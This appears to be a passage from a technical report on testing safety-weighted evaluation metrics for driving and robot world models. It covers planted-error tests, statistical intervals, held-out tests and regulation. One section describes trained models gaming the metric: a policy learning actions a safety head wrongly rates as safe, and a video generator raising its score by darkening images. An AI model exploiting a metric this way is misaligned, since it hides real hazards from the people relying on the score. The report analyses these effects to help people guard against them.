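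Larger objects still count for more inside the boxes. If a truck covers 16,000 pixels and a pedestrian covers 160, the pedestrian accounts for about 1 per cent of the weighted area. Averaging the error within each box first, and then over the boxes, would fix this. But it would still treat a parked car and a child in the road alike, and it wouldn't distinguish between drawing a pedestrian half a metre too close and half a metre too far away.

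When a model predicts the future, region weighting can also bring back the distortion that comes from weighting outcomes. The boxes come from the real future image, so a pixel gets extra weight only if the pedestrian actually steps out. In the earlier ghost example, where the pedestrian steps out with a probability of 10 per cent, counting errors inside the box nine times as much raises the best-scoring ghost from a tenth of the pedestrian's contrast to half:

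$$\frac{9 \times 0.1}{9 \times 0.1 + 0.9} = 0.5 .$$

The loss used in the accident experiments, which gives extra weight to road users, has the same flaw in principle, but the extra weights are too small for the flaw to have a large effect. The reconstruction software avoids this flaw because it rebuilds a scene that has already happened. A forecasting model could avoid it by using weights that don't depend on the outcome, for example by giving extra weight to the whole strip of road ahead of the car, whether or not anyone steps into it.

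## How can a safety-weighted metric be checked?

A safety-weighted metric can rank models in the wrong order even when developers choose the weights carefully. For example, the object tracker may fail on blurred images, or the boxes may leave out people who matter for safety. Simple tests on edited recordings reveal some of these faults. Developers can find others only by comparing the metric with what happens when robots and cars act, which requires more data than most published studies have.

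### Plant errors of known danger

A tester can edit one mistake into a copy of a real recording and score the copy as if it were a model's prediction. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of it. As in the earlier example, the pedestrian covers 160 of the frame's 163,840 pixels and differs from the background by 0.3. The table shows the pixel-level error for four edits.

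| Planted error | Effect on the car | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deleted | Sets off towards the person | 0.000088 | 40.6 dB |
| Scene frozen with the pedestrian still on the kerb | Sets off towards the person | 0.000176 | 37.6 dB |
| Litter bin of the same size and contrast deleted from the pavement | None | 0.000088 | 40.6 dB |
| Whole image darkened by 0.02 | None | 0.000400 | 34.0 dB |

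A good metric would score both dangerous edits (the missing pedestrian and the frozen scene) worse than both harmless ones (the missing bin and the darkened image). Squared error gets only one of these four comparisons right, scoring the frozen scene worse than the missing bin. It scores the missing pedestrian and the missing bin the same, and the darkened image worst of all. The missing bin also serves as a control for any traces the editing software leaves in the image, because a metric that penalizes those traces rather than the pedestrian's absence would penalize the missing bin as well.

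Metrics that track an object can fail for another reason. Suppose a metric measures the distance between the real pedestrian and the predicted one. After the deletion there is no predicted pedestrian, and if the software skips such frames, the deletion adds nothing to the measured error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used a metric with this flaw. It checked whether generated road users followed a prescribed path, but averaged only over frames in which a detector had found a road user. A pedestrian who vanished from an otherwise empty street would drop out of that average. A fixed penalty for each missing object would correct this.

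Testers should also vary the strength of each edit. The score should get steadily worse as the predicted pedestrian moves away from the real position, but slight darkening should hardly affect it. Strong darkening can hide a person, so testers have to find the level at which darkening becomes harmful. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver assistance systems, alters camera images at different intensities, both in recordings and while a system drives in a simulator. The metric should start to respond at the intensity where the car starts to drive worse.

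### What raises V-JEPA 2's prediction error?

V-JEPA 2 is a video model that predicts latent states. Researchers often treat high prediction error in such models as a sign of a physically impossible event, which would make the error useful as an alarm. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this interpretation with deliberately introduced changes.

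In one test, 192 videos of interacting objects were cut into windows of 16 frames, and each window was replaced with a single repeated frame. The still versions had a higher average error than the real videos. In the average video, about 84 per cent of the real windows scored no higher than their still versions. This result is somewhat ambiguous, because a ball that hangs in mid-air for 16 frames does look odd.

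The changes in appearance are easier to interpret. Darkening a whole window or shifting its colours throughout lowered the error, even though every object moved as before. Changing only the last four frames had no clear effect. In both tests, the encoder received the whole window, including the frames the model was supposed to predict, so the results may not hold for a true forecast.

Another experiment, by Hristov and colleagues, did use true forecasts. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Normally the sphere would stop at the platform and fall through the opening, so the other two outcomes are impossible. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest. Its average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so at the platform, falling through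 had the lower error even though it was impossible.

Testing whether the error responds to actions would not have revealed this kind of fault. In three world models that take actions as input, the error rose when researchers supplied a wrong action, as it should. But in one of them, DINO-WM, the error rose 16 times as much for a colour change that altered the pixels by about the same amount as the wrong action did.

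Prediction error can still be useful as a warning. It worked for the simulated car on a slippery patch, where the error reflected the car's position. The sphere experiment covers only one kind of artificial scene, but it shows why testers should vary the setting, because an average over the platform and the opening would have hidden the reversal.

### Report misses and false alarms apart

Hristov and colleagues also set an alarm threshold using 24 separate versions of the scene and applied it to 256 new ones. The threshold's balanced accuracy was 53.9 per cent, slightly better than guessing. The error rates for each setting, calculated from the published figures, are much more informative.

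| Setting | False alarms on possible events | Missed impossible events |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | about 46% |
| Opening | about 38% | about 1% |

The alarm seems nearly perfect if you count only its misses over the opening, and the same one-sided grading favoured the mislabelled robot model. Testers should therefore publish the rates of both misses and false alarms, with the number of cases behind each, so that a model can't score well by always predicting danger.

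Researchers should report hazard detection separately from video quality. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for a system that trains robot-arm policies inside a video world model. A network called the safety head estimates the probability that each planned step will bring the arm into contact with an obstacle. The researchers evaluated the safety head by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen step with contact gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without. A safety head that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

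| Group of tasks | FVD (lower is better) | PSNR | SSIM | Hazard detection (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.9 | 24.6 dB | 0.894 | 97.0% |
| Goal | 137.8 | 22.1 dB | 0.868 | 94.6% |
| Object | 147.9 | 23.5 dB | 0.881 | 92.7% |
| Long | 97.7 | 21.9 dB | 0.854 | 91.3% |

The Long tasks have the second-best FVD but the worst hazard detection. The Object tasks have better PSNR and SSIM than the Goal tasks but worse hazard detection. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted hazard detection from the video-quality scores. Video quality may still matter, because the four groups contain different scenes.

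ROC-AUC is also limited because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, while a robot has to use one. If the estimates for safe and dangerous steps are normally distributed with equal spread, a ROC-AUC of 97 per cent means that catching 95 per cent of contacts causes false alarms on about 15 per cent of safe steps.

ROC-AUC also ignores calibration. SafeDojo's training aims to keep the average of the 16 highest contact estimates in a run below 0.2, and the selected policy reached 0.101. If the safety head had reported half the true probabilities, its ROC-AUC would be the same, but the true average would be 0.202, just over the limit. The researchers caution that the 0.101 figure doesn't prove that the policy stays within a real safety limit. In simulated tests with obstacles close to the target object, the policy completed 64.5 per cent of tasks but only 53.3 per cent without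 a collision, so in about one run in nine it completed the task but hit something on the way.

### Compare the metric with outcomes it was not built on

A metric can pass these tests and still predict driving results badly, as SafeDrive's fall from third to fifth place suggests. Testers therefore need closed-loop results from models, planners and scenes that were not used to design the metric. A formula that works for one planner or a particular set of junctions may fail with another planner or on motorways.

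Wang and colleagues, who compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, propose a shorter formula that multiplies the collision, road and progress terms. It does as well as the full PDM Score, but they tested it only on the eight systems they had used to find it. With eight systems, a meaningless formula has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.83. Five terms can be multiplied in 31 combinations. If these were meaningless and independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.83 would be $1 - 0.99^{31} \approx 27$ per cent. Real combinations share terms, which lowers this chance, but only a test on new systems can confirm the formula.

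Small samples also leave wide uncertainty around a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ systems. The usual approximation transforms $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}} .$$

The reported rank correlation between displacement error and driving score is −0.36 over seven systems, which gives $z = -0.377 \pm 0.98$, or a correlation between −0.88 and +0.54. Displacement error could predict driving score very well, or systems with larger errors could tend to drive better. For the PDM Score's correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, the range is 0.53 to 0.98. The approximation is rough for rank correlations in such small samples, but it shows how little seven or eight systems can establish. On these figures alone, the PDM Score's apparent advantage over displacement error is not statistically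 significant ($z \approx 1.6$, where about 2 would be needed). A tester needs about 30 systems to show that a metric with a measured correlation of 0.6 has a true correlation above 0.3.

The systems being compared also have to differ in the outcome that the metric is meant to predict. *WorldLens* (2025) rates the realism of pedestrians in videos from six driving world models on a scale up to 10. Average ratings range from 2.29 to 2.41, and the median is 2 for every model. Ranking these six models could not show that a metric works, because they are almost equally bad.

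Agreement over all road users can hide disagreement about those who influence the car. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that the quality of simulated traffic often differed when researchers assessed only these road users instead of the standard selection. Testers should therefore check agreement separately for this group.

### Are near misses a good stand-in for crashes?

Crashes are too rare to be the only outcome used to check a metric. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking as a sign of crash risk on particular stretches of road, cites an estimate that it would take decades of data to prove an automated driving system safe using crashes alone. Traffic researchers have long used substitutes such as near-crashes. According to the paper, a substitute is valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data would, so its validity depends on the question being studied.

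The European Commission tested two such indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, lists the results from October 2026. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a ROC-AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. Separating crashes from near-crashes would be a harder test, and a more useful one for a metric that has to tell the two apart.

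An indicator that works for one kind of conflict may fail for another. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) therefore matches indicators to the geometry of the encounter and to when they become available. For example, post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, can be measured only after the encounter. A tester can use the measured value to grade a finished prediction, but a car can't use it to decide whether to brake.

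*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) compared 33 safety indicators, with up to 51 variants, for a single situation, following another vehicle. The indicators date from 1967 to 2022, and none had become an accepted standard.

### How many tests without a miss are enough?

Suppose a model detects the danger in all of $n$ independent tests. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

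$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no misses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true miss rate is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

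The tests must be independent, and video frames seldom are. If the neutral model's 30 correct decisions during the dummy crossings were independent, they would rule out error rates above about 10 per cent. But they came from six crossings, and six tests without an error rule out only rates above 39 per cent.

When a test does contain misses, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases and $z = 1.96$, it is

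$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Vista predicted 9 of 100 real collisions, which gives an interval of $0.105 \pm 0.057$, or 4.8 to 16.2 per cent. The interval is not centred on 9 per cent because a small observed share is more likely to be too low than too high by the same amount. The simpler formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is unreliable for rare events. If the model had no misses, the formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that the model was proven perfect.

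| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real collisions predicted, Vista | 9 of 100 | 4.8–16.2% |
| Real collisions predicted, neutral model | 86 of 100 | 77.9–91.5% |
| False collisions on uneventful clips, Vista | 1 of 50 | 0.4–10.5% |
| False collisions on uneventful clips, neutral model | 4 of 50 | 3.2–18.8% |

The neutral model's lead in predicting collisions is far larger than chance would likely produce. Its higher rate of false collisions could be due to chance, but the true rate may also be well above the observed 8 per cent, at almost 19 per cent.

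### When developers start to optimise the metric

A metric that predicts safety today may stop doing so once developers choose or train models by it. Selection alone can distort a score. Suppose 20 models all miss 10 per cent of hazards, and a developer tests each on 100 scenes. By chance, the best of them will miss only about 5 per cent. If the developer picks that model and publishes its score, the published miss rate will be about half the true one. Testing the model on new scenes would give a rate of about 10 per cent.

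Training has a stronger effect because it changes the model to suit the metric. A policy trained against a safety head will tend to learn actions that the safety head wrongly rates as safe, just as a planner tends to choose plans that its model rates too favorably. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety that a model used to evaluate a system must be sufficiently independent of it, since components that share data and internal representations can fail together. SafeDojo's collision rates in the simulator are therefore better evidence than the safety head's estimates.

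Hristov and colleagues point out that developers already use prediction error to select physically plausible videos. If V-JEPA 2 responds to darkening in the same way there, the selection would partly favour dark videos, and a video generator trained on the same score could raise its score by darkening the picture.

Held-out tests can reveal such effects. SafeDojo's policies trained with obstacles near the target object. In that arrangement, they completed 8.25 percentage points more tasks without a collision than the best rival. The lead shrank to 0.12 points when the obstacles were farther away but in the arm's path, an arrangement none of the policies had trained on. Publishing only the first result would have greatly overstated the advantage.

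A held-out test becomes less reliable with use because developers learn something about the hidden scenes from every published score. Organisers can limit the number of submissions and replace some of the scenarios each year. They also need a reference model that nobody adjusts to the test. If its score falls after the scenarios change, the new ones are harder. If its score holds steady while the leading models' scores fall, those models had probably adapted to the old scenarios. Replacing scenarios doesn't fix a loophole in the formula itself, such as a tracker that skips missing pedestrians.

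### What regulators ask for

Recent rules for automated driving leave much of the choice of metrics to manufacturers. In June 2026 the United Nations adopted common regulations. According to UN News (2026), they require an audited safety management system, credible virtual test tools and continuous monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer that tests a driving system inside a world model would presumably have to show that the world model is credible.

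According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers can therefore choose indicators that suit their vehicles, including ones that merely make them look good. In proposals for the accompanying guidance, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the standard is a competent and careful human driver. The proposals favor no single method of comparison, and manufacturers would be expected to select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

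The same proposals refer manufacturers to *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International. Evaluators can apply its metrics to single test scenarios, and an outside evaluator can add up the measurements over a period of driving on public roads. The US road safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 for an update of its voluntary guidance. The update may include a chapter on advanced testing methods.

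Someone still has to decide how much safety is enough, and the Law Commissions recommended that in Britain ministers set this standard with help from experts. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says that a single measure based on accident statistics is inadequate. It calls for both lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, and leading indicators, which give early signs of harm.

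The same division of labour would suit a metric for world models. A public body or an independent safety team could set the weights before it sees any results, while the developers supply the predictions. Readers can check the outcome only if the developers publish the following with each score:

- the weights, who chose them, and how far they could change before the ranking does
- the numbers of misses and false alarms, with intervals, for each kind of hazard
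- the results of the planted-error tests, including the ones the metric failed
- how many models and formulas the developers tried before settling on these
- an unweighted score on the same scenes.

### Hazards nobody listed

A planted error tests only for a danger that somebody has thought of. SafeDojo's labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so its safety head isn't trained to predict how hard the contact was or how narrowly the arm missed. To find other dangers, testers can have people watch a random sample of predictions without a checklist. They can also check the unweighted score, which may show a large error where the weights are low. Monitoring after deployment matters most, because it can reveal harms that were missing from both the test set and the metric. After each incident, engineers can replay the scene and check whether the metric would have penalised a model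 for failing to predict the incident.

Engineers can also use the incidents to estimate roughly how incomplete the list is. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents. If 200 incidents include 12 kinds that occurred only once, that chance is about 6 per cent. The figure depends on how finely engineers sort the incidents, and it assumes that conditions stay the same. It would be too low after a move to a city with trams, for example.
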